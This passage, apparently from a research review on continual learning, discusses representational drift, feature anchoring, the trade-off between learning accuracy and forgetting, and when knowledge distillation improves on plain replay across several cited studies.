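To test whether drift and new learning are connected, Si and Qin added a penalty to replay. After the first task, they stored the activations $r_1^{\ell}(x)$ of a fixed set of first-task images at the last two stages of the network, $\ell=3$ and $\ell=4$. During all later tasks, the loss was

$$L=L_{\text{replay}}+\lambda_a\left\langle\frac{\lVert r^{\ell}(x)-r_1^{\ell}(x)\rVert^2}{\langle\lVert r_1^{\ell}\rVert^2\rangle}\right\rangle_{x,\ell},$$

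where the angle brackets stand for averages and $\lambda_a$ sets the strength of the anchor. This is feature distillation with stored activations as targets, applied to one task out of 20. Drift at the end of the sequence was

$$1-\big\langle\cos\!\big(r_1(x),\,r_{20}(x)\big)\big\rangle_x,$$

where $r_{20}(x)$ is the activation after the last task. It is 0 if no activation vector has changed direction and 1 if every vector has turned by a right angle.

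The anchor penalizes changes in a vector's length as well as its direction, while the drift measure reflects only direction. If a vector doubles in length, the drift is 0 but the penalty is 1 (before multiplying by $\lambda_a$). If it turns by a right angle and keeps its length, the drift is 1 and the penalty is 2.

As the anchor grew stronger, drift fell and accuracy on the first task stayed stable, but the network learned new tasks less well. Si and Qin measured new-task learning by the best validation accuracy the network reached on each new task while training on it. They plotted the results as curves without printed values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

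The experiment was also a hard test for anchoring because replay alone had already preserved the first task. The buffer held 300 images per class, almost a quarter of ImageNet's training images for those classes. An anchor could add little retention, so its harm to new-task learning was easier to see than any benefit. An online learner with a few stored images per class has more to gain from anchoring.

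Si and Qin acknowledge several limits of their study. The network was given the task identity at test time, and drift may behave differently in the class-incremental setting, where it can also make the network confuse old classes with new ones. Anchoring may therefore be more useful in that setting. They did not vary the order of the tasks. The four training methods also differed in how well they retained old tasks, how well they learned new ones and how far they moved the weights, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences determines drift.

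The anchoring experiment also does not prove that drift is useful. The penalty may have restricted changes that new tasks needed, and drift may have been only a by-product of those changes. Another kind of anchor might suppress drift with less harm to learning new tasks.

There is some evidence that anchoring can interfere less with new learning. *Keep Moving* (2023) restricted learning to changes that leave the first task's outputs largely unaffected, and the network's ability to learn the next task decreased only slightly. Also constraining the remaining directions, which the old outputs do not depend on, reduced that ability far more. The network with only the first restriction also retained more and learned more than one trained with EWC.

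This may explain much of the cost that Si and Qin found. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, the last two stages of a standard ResNet-18 produce 75,264 activations, and the anchor applied to all of them. The first task had only five classes, so its outputs were five numbers per image. Douillard and colleagues also found that matching every activation worked much worse than matching sums of them.

### Drift in recurrent networks and in brains

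Si and Qin also trained a recurrent network, whose internal state changes during each trial, on 18 tasks modelled on laboratory tests of perception and decision-making. With replay, it kept at least 95% accuracy on almost every earlier task, but the correlation between its activity patterns after the first task and after the last fell to 0.59. The average activity of individual units was more stable (correlation 0.63) than the timing of their activity within a trial (0.43). EWC and LwF did not learn these tasks reliably enough for a comparison.

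Neuroscientists observe a similar combination of stable performance and changing activity in animals. They call it representational drift and use the term only for changes that occur while behaviour stays the same, so features that move as a network forgets would not count. *Learning continually with representational drift* lists reports of drift in rodents, monkeys, songbirds, humans and zebrafish. Drift is fastest in the hippocampus, which forms new memories quickly, and slower in areas that handle early sensory processing or movement. It is not universal, since bats that fly fixed routes keep very stable hippocampal activity.

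As in the artificial networks, the overall structure can survive while individual cells change. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* followed cells in mice for 32 days. The cells' activity drifted at right angles to the differences between contexts, so a decoder fitted at one time could still identify the context weeks later.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether drift has a function. *Learning continually with representational drift* describes it as a by-product of balancing stability and plasticity, while *Stability through plasticity* proposes that it reduces interference from noise and new learning. Experimental results also conflict. New tasks sped up the drift of old representations in artificial networks, but exposure to new environments slowed drift in mice. Some of the measured drift may not reflect changes in the brain's wiring,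 since *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* found that changes in how animals sample a stimulus can produce similar patterns.

Until recently, researchers could not alter drift in an animal without also altering its experience. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) inhibited one group of cells in mice and markedly reduced drift in a region downstream. Researchers could now conceivably run an animal version of the anchoring experiment to test whether mice with less drift learn new tasks less well. GoodSmith and colleagues also found that drift was concentrated around transitions between episodes, much as old features in an image network move most at a task switch.

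### Why plasticity matters more in a single pass

Si and Qin's networks could train on each task until they stopped improving, which an online learner cannot do. *Improving Plasticity in Online Continual Learning via Collaborative Learning* compared online and offline replay on CIFAR-100. Online replay learned each new task less well, even with several updates per batch, and the extra updates could increase forgetting.

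The paper relates final accuracy to two quantities. Learning accuracy is $A_{j,j}$, the accuracy on task $j$ just after the network has trained on it. Relative forgetting is the share of the best accuracy on the task that the network has lost by the end of all $T$ tasks:

$$f_j=1-\frac{A_{T,j}}{\max_i A_{i,j}}.$$

This differs from the relative forgetting of Hess and colleagues, who divided the loss by what training on the task had added. Since the best accuracy is at least as high as the accuracy just after learning,

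$$A_{T,j}=(1-f_j)\max_i A_{i,j}\ \ge\ A_{j,j}\,(1-f_j).$$

Averaging over the tasks gives the approximate bound

$$\text{final accuracy}\ \gtrsim\ \mathrm{LA}\times(1-\mathrm{RF}),$$

where LA is average learning accuracy and RF is average relative forgetting.

The bound is exact for each task but only approximate for the averages. Suppose a network learns one task to 90% accuracy and then loses 80% of that accuracy, and learns another to 50% and loses nothing. It ends with 18% and 50%, an average of 34%. Multiplying the average accuracy it learned (70%) by the average fraction it kept (0.6) gives 42%, which is too high because the network forgot more of the task it had learned better.

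The bound helps show when an anchor is worthwhile. Suppose a network with a weak anchor has a learning accuracy of 70% and loses 40% of it, which gives a final accuracy of about 42%. A stronger anchor reduces relative forgetting to 25% but lowers learning accuracy to 50%, so final accuracy falls to about 37.5%. The stronger anchor would raise final accuracy only if learning accuracy stayed above 56%.

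Something similar happens with ER-ACE, which protects old classes by leaving them out of the loss on incoming images. The next table compares it with ordinary replay in single-pass training. All values are percentages averaged over ten runs.

| Benchmark and buffer | Method | Learning accuracy | Relative forgetting | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 500 images | Replay | 83.1 | 31.6 | 56.7 |
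| CIFAR-10, 500 images | ER-ACE | 57.7 | 12.3 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 1,000 images | Replay | 53.8 | 55.7 | 24.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 1,000 images | ER-ACE | 38.5 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 images | Replay | 50.8 | 23.1 | 39.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 images | ER-ACE | 41.6 | 10.6 | 39.4 |

On CIFAR-10, ER-ACE forgot far less than replay, but its final accuracy was about 3 points lower, a gap not much larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100 with 1,000 stored images, replay forgot more than half of what it had learned, and ER-ACE's reduced forgetting outweighed its lower accuracy on new tasks. With 5,000 stored images, replay forgot less, and ER-ACE no longer had an advantage.

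In the class-incremental setting, learning accuracy reflects both plasticity and bias toward new classes. A network that assigns nearly every image to one of the newest classes scores well on the current task and poorly on old ones. This bias in the head may therefore explain part of both replay's high learning accuracy and its high forgetting.

The bound can also be loose. On Tiny ImageNet split into 100 two-class tasks, with 2,000 stored images, ER-ACE had a learning accuracy of 5.6% and a relative forgetting of 57.4%. These give a lower bound of 5.6% × (1 − 0.574) = 2.4%, but final accuracy was 13.6%. Under ER-ACE, a network learns much of what it knows about a task from replay after the task has ended.

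### Two networks that learn from each other

The paper's remedy, collaborative continual learning with a distillation chain (CCL-DC), is meant to raise learning accuracy. Two networks with the same architecture train on the same stream and the same replayed images. Each learns from the labels and from the other's current predictions.

The chain uses increasingly altered versions of each image. Starting from the original $x_0$, the learner crops and flips it to get $x_1$, then applies two rounds of stronger random changes to get $x_2$ and $x_3$. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two networks' softened probabilities, the loss for the first network is

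$$L=L_{\text{base}}+\lambda_1\sum_{i=0}^{3}L_{\text{cls}}(x_i)+\lambda_2\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_2(x_0)\,\Vert\,p_1(x_0)\big)+\sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_2(x_i)\,\Vert\,p_1(x_{i-1})\big)\Big].$$

Here $L_{\text{base}}$ is the full loss of the replay method that CCL-DC extends, and $L_{\text{cls}}$ is that method's classification loss. The second network has the same loss with the roles reversed. In the last sum, each network matches its peer's prediction on a harder version of the image. Those predictions tend to be less confident, so matching them discourages overconfidence, which is why even an untrained teacher brings a small gain.

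With replay and 2,000 stored images on CIFAR-100, final accuracy rose from 31.9% to 44.5%. Learning accuracy rose from 51.5% to 70.9%, while relative forgetting fell slightly, from 39.1% to 37.7%. The change in learning accuracy alone would have raised the product in the bound from 31.4% to 43.1%, and the reduction in forgetting adds only one more point.

CCL-DC raised final accuracy for all six replay methods tested, on four datasets and with every buffer size. Unlike anchoring, it made ER-ACE learn new tasks better but forget more. With 2,000 stored images on CIFAR-100, ER-ACE's relative forgetting nearly doubled, from 17.7% to 34.2%, but its learning accuracy rose from 40.0% to 68.4% and its final accuracy from 34.2% to 45.1%. The extra distillation loss covers all classes, including those that ER-ACE leaves out, which restores plasticity and, according to the paper, also causes more feature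 drift.

The second network accounts for only part of the gain. The next table separates the components, using replay with 2,000 images on CIFAR-100.

| Version | Learning accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 51.5 | 31.9 |
| Replay with the extra altered images, no distillation | 64.0 | 38.2 |
| One network that distils from its own predictions on harder images | 68.6 | 41.3 |
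| Two networks, without the chain | 68.8 | 41.1 |
| Full CCL-DC | 70.9 | 44.5 |

A single network with the chain achieved about three quarters of the full gain. The two-network versions also average both networks' predictions at test time, but using only one network's predictions lowered the full method's accuracy by less than a point.

CCL-DC improved the features as well as the head. Accuracy with class prototypes rose from 36.6% to 44.8%. The moving-average teacher of Michel and colleagues improved prototype accuracy much less. Their tests used a smaller buffer, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that learning from a peer improves the features more than learning from a moving-average teacher.

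### Combining a peer with the past

CCL-DC has no teacher that represents the network's past, so it relies on replay to limit forgetting. Su, Liang and colleagues (2025) added such a teacher in *Multi-level Collaborative Distillation Meets Global Workspace Model*. They average the weights of the two students after every update and keep a running average of the result, with the same rate of 0.01 as Michel and colleagues. Each student distils from its peer and from this running average. At the end of every task, the method moves each student's weights halfway towards the running average, which keeps the two students from drifting apart.

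Their experiments replayed only 10 images per update, compared with 64 for CCL-DC, so accuracies are lower than in the original paper. The table shows the results of adding the parts one at a time to replay on CIFAR-100, with 1,000 stored images.

| Version | Learning accuracy (%) | Relative forgetting (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 63.4 | 78.5 | 14.3 |
| With distillation between two students | 69.8 | 67.2 | 23.6 |
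| With merging of weights as well | 72.4 | 62.4 | 27.9 |
| With distillation from the running average as well | 57.8 | 33.6 | 38.4 |

The last step lowered learning accuracy by almost 15 points, or a fifth. But the network kept 66.4% of its learning accuracy, up from 37.6%, so final accuracy still rose by more than 10 points. Giving up learning accuracy to reduce forgetting fails in the strong-anchor example but works here because the network was forgetting so much.

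Distillation from a teacher that represents the past thus mainly raises the $1-\mathrm{RF}$ term of the bound, often while lowering learning accuracy. Distillation from a peer mainly raises the learning accuracy term, and its effect on forgetting varies. Peer distillation lowered relative forgetting by 11 points with 1,000 stored images, but by less than 1 point with 5,000, where it raised learning accuracy by 8 points.

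The division does not always hold. When Su and colleagues added the running-average teacher to MLG, another replay method, on ImageNet-100 with 5,000 stored images, learning accuracy rose from 51.6% to 64.3% and relative forgetting rose from 28.5% to 32.6%. The teacher's effect therefore depends on what the underlying method already restricts.

A model held too closely to its past states still learns new tasks less well. Su and colleagues found that final accuracy levelled off beyond a certain weight on the running-average teacher, which they attribute to students imitating the teacher too closely to learn new tasks. Merging the weights every 10 updates instead of once per task also sharply reduced learning accuracy. Smaller buffers needed a stronger teacher because there was more forgetting to prevent, which agrees with the bound.

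The combined method usually beat CCL-DC. With replay on CIFAR-100, its final accuracy was 38.4% with 1,000 stored images and 21.6% with 100, compared with 27.9% and 11.8% for CCL-DC. With 500 stored images, its old features also drifted less than CCL-DC's. Here, less drift accompanied higher accuracy, unlike in Si and Qin's experiment, where replay had already prevented most of the forgetting and the anchor's targets never changed.

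On a video benchmark with 101 kinds of human action split into 20 tasks, the two methods learned new tasks about equally well, with accuracies of 82.7% and 81.9%. The combined method lost 38.9% of its accuracy and finished at 51.8%, while CCL-DC lost 51.9% and finished at 39.8%.

Both methods need more time and memory than replay. On CIFAR-100 with 1,000 stored images, replay took 181 seconds and 297 megabytes of graphics memory, CCL-DC took 638 seconds and 1,288 megabytes, and the combined method took 463 seconds and 851 megabytes. How much the extra teacher helps depends on the buffer and the dataset. On ImageNet-100 with 10,000 stored images, two students with merged weights raised replay's accuracy from 24.5% to 41.6%, and distilling from the running average added only 0.8 points more.

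## What distillation adds to plain replay

Adding a teacher to replay preserves old knowledge, but it also softens the training targets and uses memory and computation that could have gone to more stored images or more updates. Higher accuracy with a teacher therefore doesn't show which of these changes helped, or whether plain replay could have done as well with the same resources.

### Equal computation and unlimited storage

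Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, compared methods at equal computation. They argued that training costs much more than storage. Storing all of CLEAR, a large continual-learning benchmark, costs a few cents a month, while training on it once costs about $100. They therefore let every method keep all past data and limited the number of weight updates at each stage of the stream.

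The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. One dataset, ImageNet2K, adds 1,000 new classes to ImageNet's 1,000. The 1.2 million original images were in storage from the start, and another 1.2 million arrived in 20 stages. Each stage allowed 400 updates on batches of 1,500 images, enough to process about half of the stored data at first and a quarter by the end. The other dataset has 580,000 photographs of landmarks in the order people uploaded them, and each stage allowed 100 updates.

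The baseline sampled equally from all stored classes and trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Prabhu and colleagues added four distillation losses to it in turn, including the squared distance between logits used in Dark Experience Replay (DER) and the cosine loss used in LUCIR.

A teacher adds computation to each update because it has to process the images too. It only needs a forward pass, which computes its outputs, while the student also needs a backward pass to compute gradients. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so if a forward pass takes 1 unit, an ordinary update takes 3 and an update with a teacher takes 4. Prabhu and colleagues gave distillation two thirds as many updates as the baseline, or 267 instead of 400. By this estimate, equal computation would have allowed three quarters as many, or 300, so the comparison put distillation at a slight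 disadvantage.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for the baseline and for the squared distance between logits, one of the best of the four losses.

| Stream | Replay | Replay with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet2K, new images in random order | 55.9 | 54.9 |
| ImageNet2K, a few new classes at a time | 64.9 | 64.0 |
| Landmarks | 35.7 | 26.4 |

All four losses did worse than the baseline on all three streams. They did not reduce forgetting either, since the baseline was as good or slightly better on the original ImageNet classes. The result held when Prabhu and colleagues divided the streams into 50 or 200 stages.

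The number of updates seems to explain much of the difference. On landmarks, distillation finished 11.4 points behind with a budget of 40 updates per stage and 3.9 points behind with 400. No run gave both methods the same number of updates, so the experiment cannot show whether distillation makes each update more or less effective. DER also avoids some of the teacher's computation by storing logits that the network has already computed.

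The main objection to the experiment is that it assumes unlimited storage, whereas an online learner usually has a small buffer. A teacher is most useful when it retains information that is no longer in the stored images. Buzzega and colleagues suspect that stored logits help with classes that have dropped out of the buffer. When every old image is available, replay can supply the same information directly. Prabhu and colleagues agree that existing methods suit limited memory better than limited computation.

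Their streams also lack an abrupt task switch. When new classes arrive 50 at a time and the learner samples all classes equally, the new ones make up about 5% of each batch in the first stage and 2.5% in the last. In the experiments of Caccia and colleagues, new classes made up half of each batch, which caused the features of old classes to shift sharply. When new images are so rare, there is much less sudden change for a teacher to prevent.

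Prabhu and colleagues also reject privacy as a reason for using a small buffer. A rule that requires deleting old data would apply to the buffer too, and a trained network can itself reveal some of its training images. Their argument is weaker for devices with little memory.

Two other experiments suggest that the amount of replay can matter more than the distillation loss. *FSC-Net* (2025) trains a fast and a slow network together, then consolidates the slow one by replaying stored examples. In this consolidation phase, plain replay reached 91.7% on handwritten digits and 33.3% on Split CIFAR-10, while replay with distillation from the fast network reached 90.2% and 31.6%. The difference on CIFAR-10 was not statistically significant. The paper suggests that the fast network was a poor teacher because it favoured recent tasks. It did find distillation useful earlier, while the slow network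 was still learning each task.

*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained language models on replayed material, using distillation as the training signal. Increasing replay steps from 28 to 70 raised the average score by 2.3 points, while adding two more loss terms raised it by only 0.2.

### A teacher that has learned nothing

*Improving Plasticity in Online Continual Learning via Collaborative Learning* tested whether distillation helps even when the teacher is untrained. The student learned CIFAR-100 in a single pass with replay, and an extra loss pulled its predictions towards those of a second network with random weights that were never trained. Final accuracy rose from 24.5% to 27.1% with 1,000 stored images, and from 31.9% to 34.8% with 2,000. Both gains are large compared with the variation over ten runs.

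An untrained network has no knowledge of old classes to preserve. The paper's explanation is that its predictions make the student less confident. Suppose that the untrained network gives each of $m$ classes the same probability, $1/m$. If $q_k$ is the student's probability for class $k$ and $y$ is the correct class, then at a temperature of 1 the loss is, apart from a constant,

$$L=-\log q_y-\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_k\log q_k.$$

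It is lowest when

$$q_y=\frac{1+\lambda/m}{1+\lambda},\qquad q_k=\frac{\lambda/m}{1+\lambda}\quad(k\neq y).$$

With 100 classes and a $\lambda$ of 0.1, the best probabilities are 0.91 for the correct class and about 0.0009 for each of the others, so the correct logit should lead the others by $\ln(1+m/\lambda)$, or about 6.9. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the lead grows. Limiting the lead like this is the same as label smoothing, a common way to reduce overfitting by training on slightly softened labels. It may be especially useful with a small buffer, because a network that sees the same few images repeatedly can become very confident about them without learning more about their classes.

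The paper's tests with a single network support this explanation. Distilling from the network's less confident predictions on heavily altered images raised accuracy. Distilling in the opposite direction, with predictions on easier versions as targets for harder ones, reduced accuracy to 35.0%, compared with 38.2% without distillation.

Softer predictions explain only part of a trained teacher's benefit. With 2,000 stored images, replay gained 2.9 points from the untrained teacher, about a third of what it gained when two networks taught each other without the extra altered images. Michel and colleagues' moving-average teacher also produced a much larger gain than the untrained teacher did.

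The untrained teacher did better than DER++, which reached 25.1% and 32.3% on the same stream with the two buffer sizes. So the outputs that the network recorded early in a single pass were less useful as targets than the outputs of a random network.

The test covered one dataset and one replay method. It reported only final accuracy, so it is unclear whether the student retained old tasks better or learned new ones better. It also did not include label smoothing, which needs no second network.

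### Perfect memory and co-observation

At best, a teacher can help a network keep everything it has learned. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess and colleagues tested how well a network would perform if it forgot nothing. They divided each dataset at random into four portions with the same mix of classes and trained on one portion after another. They then evaluated the features with a linear probe trained on all the data.

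An ensemble of saved copies of the network provided perfect retention, as in earlier work by the same authors. For comparison, another network continued training at each stage on all the data seen so far. Every method had the same number of updates per stage.

The table shows probe accuracy (%) on ImageNet-100 after the last portion. The right column is for Barlow Twins, which learns features without labels. Distillation used a snapshot teacher and no stored images. The distillation method was Learning without Forgetting (LwF) for the supervised network and CaSSLe for the Barlow Twins network.

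| Training | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| One portion after another | 78.3 | 69.3 |
| Replay, 1,250 images per portion | 79.4 | 69.7 |
| Replay, 6,250 images per portion | 80.6 | 71.6 |
| Replay, 12,500 images per portion | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| Distillation | 79.9 | 72.1 |
| Ensemble of saved copies | 80.6 | 71.3 |
| All data so far at each stage | 82.8 | 73.5 |

Distillation came close to the ensemble when labels were available and did slightly better when they weren't. In both cases, distillation beat replay with the smallest buffer, even though it stored no images. But neither distillation nor the ensemble reached the accuracy of training on all the data so far.

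Hess and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to a lack of co-observation, the benefit of training on data from different stages together. Networks tend to learn the simplest features that work on their current data. A feature that is useful only across several stages may be unnecessary within each one, so the network never learns it. In the earlier example of black dogs and white cats, a network that learns to detect only colour has no information about ear shape to retain.

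In a demonstration with handwritten digits, the first task was to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images, and the second was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in noisy images. The models were then tested on telling odd from even in noisy images, which requires a skill from each task. The ensemble did better than a network trained on the two tasks in turn, so some of the difficulty came from forgetting. A network trained on both tasks together did better still. The ensemble had features for recognising odd digits and features for handling noise, but it had never had to use them together.

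Replay can provide some co-observation because it mixes old and new images in the same batch. With 12,500 images per portion, it closed about a third of the gap between the ensemble and training on all data so far with labels, and about 60% without them. With I-JEPA, another label-free method, it closed only 14%, which is well within the margin of error. The smallest buffer, which is closest to those in most online experiments, did not match the ensemble.

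Hess and colleagues tested two other explanations for the gap. The first was that the ensemble had more features, but compressing them to the length of a single feature vector made no difference when training used labels. The second was that the copies in the ensemble came from a network that forgot between stages, which might have made it worse at learning later portions. But building the ensemble from networks trained with distillation brought little or no improvement. The gap also remained with 8 and 12 portions.

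Overfitting may still explain part of the gap. The supervised networks made about 90 passes over each portion, and training this long on a quarter of the data may produce features that generalise less well than training on all of it. An online learner makes only one pass, so the size of its gap could be different.

Co-observation may matter more when classes arrive over time. Every random portion in this experiment contained all the classes, so the network could always compare them. In a class-incremental stream, a network can learn to separate birds from airplanes only if its training compares the two at some point, and distilling old scores on bird images does not teach it what airplanes look like. Hess and colleagues did not combine distillation with replay, so they did not measure whether a teacher helps when replay already supplies the old images.

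### Replay for transfer, distillation for stability

*Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* uses replay to help with the new task and relies on distillation for stability. Its language models have 0.5 or 7 billion parameters and learn eight tasks with only 50 examples per task. Training changes only an adapter, a small set of added weights.

After each task, the method saves some examples, a copy of the adapter, and the average gradient that the task produces in the initial adapter. When a new task arrives, the method compares the new task's gradient with the saved ones and mostly replays old tasks whose gradients point in a similar direction, because learning from them should also reduce the loss on the new task. The teacher for each replayed example is the adapter saved at the end of that example's task.

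On the TRACE benchmark, selection combined with distillation reached a final accuracy of 47.5% with the smaller model and 68.4% with the larger one, compared with 45.1% and 65.6% for replay that draws equally on all old tasks. These gains are no larger than the variation between runs. They also reflect selection and distillation together, so the contribution of distillation alone cannot be determined from them.

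A separate set of experiments compared different teachers on a sequence of 15 classification tasks.

| Teacher | Final average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4 |
| The original model | 65.9 |
| The latest snapshot | 70.3 |
| A random snapshot for each batch | 71.5 |
| The snapshot with the lowest loss on each batch | 71.5 |
| A snapshot chosen by similarity | 72.4 |

Using a random snapshot as the teacher raised accuracy by 13.1 points, compared with 14.0 for the best teacher. Even the original model, which had learned none of the tasks, provided more than half of the best teacher's gain. When the experimenters removed the part of the targets that each snapshot had in common with the original model, accuracy fell to 51.6%, below training without a teacher. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* concludes that distillation mainly keeps the model near its starting point and transfers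 little knowledge specific to one teacher.

The 14 points are a gain over plain fine-tuning, not over replay. A smaller experiment kept replay the same and changed only the teacher. The model learned an arithmetic task, then a task on Chinese texts, then another arithmetic task, while replaying the first. Adding the latest snapshot as a teacher helped slightly with new learning, raising accuracy on the third task from 15.1% to 16.7%, but hardly improved stability. It did not help with the replayed task, which had not lost accuracy without a teacher. Accuracy on the Chinese task, which the model did not replay, fell by 4.1 points without the teacher and 3.7 with it.

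The choice of teacher may matter more over longer sequences, where the latest snapshot drifts further towards the latest task. On the eight tasks of TRACE, accuracy was 45.8% when the teacher matched the replayed task, 44.5% with a random snapshot and 43.9% with the latest one. However, these differences are smaller than the standard deviations, which were about 3 points.

This finding may not apply to networks trained from scratch. All the snapshots in this study were small modifications of the same pretrained model, so they had much in common. Michel and colleagues trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-100 and found that a better-trained snapshot helped replay much more than a poorly trained one.

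### Where the findings agree

The settings differ in ways that affect how useful a teacher can be.

| Study | Training | Old data available | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhu and colleagues | Pretrained network, limited updates | Everything | Replay with and without a teacher, at roughly equal computation |
| *Improving Plasticity in Online Continual Learning via Collaborative Learning* | From scratch, single pass | 1,000 or 2,000 images | Replay with and without an untrained teacher |
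| Hess and colleagues | From scratch, many passes | None for distillation | Distillation, replay and perfect retention |
| *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* | Pretrained language model, 50 examples per task | A small sample of each task | Different teachers |

In all four, distillation constrains the student and does not replace old data. It keeps features from changing, or predictions from becoming too confident, but it cannot provide the comparisons between old and new examples that come from seeing both. Distillation can be worth the extra computation when old data are scarce, but not when all the old data are available and computation is limited.

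The studies differ on how much the teacher's knowledge matters. The choice of snapshot to use as the teacher made little difference for the language models, and an untrained teacher produced part of the gain on CIFAR-100. But in the experiments of Hess and colleagues, distillation preserved features almost as well as keeping every old copy of the network, and softer predictions alone could hardly have done that.

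### A fair test on a single-pass stream

None of these experiments compared replay with and without a trained teacher on the same single-pass stream, using the same memory and computation.

*Pushing the Limits of Distillation-Based Continual Learning via Classifier-Proximal Lightweight Plugins* (2025) offers a model for comparing methods at equal memory. It gave every method 23.5 megabytes in total, and each method filled whatever its parameters did not use with stored images. The effect of this rule depends heavily on image size. A full ResNet-18 teacher uses as much memory as 15,000 CIFAR images, so replay with that teacher and 1,000 images should be compared with plain replay of about 16,000 images, nearly a third of the CIFAR-100 training set. By the byte counts in *No Forgetting Learning* (2025), the same teacher uses as much memory as only about 310 ImageNet photographs.

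In Michel and colleagues' method, the teacher processes two views of each image and the student processes one, so an update takes computation equivalent to 5 forward passes per image, compared with 3 for plain replay. With the same computation, plain replay could train on 123 images per update instead of 74, or make five updates for every three made with distillation.

Plain replay should be free to use the extra computation in whatever way works best, because more updates on a small buffer can increase overfitting. For example, it could train on more augmented images, which improve replay even without distillation. Both versions would also need equal tuning, and the distillation weights tested should include values close to zero.

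A fair test would also need controls for the teacher's side effects. Label smoothing or an untrained teacher would show how much of the gain comes from softer predictions. For a moving-average teacher, a running average of the weights used only at test time would show how much comes from averaging. Linear probes would then show whether any remaining gain is in the features or in the head. Testing several buffer sizes would show when stored images make the teacher unnecessary.
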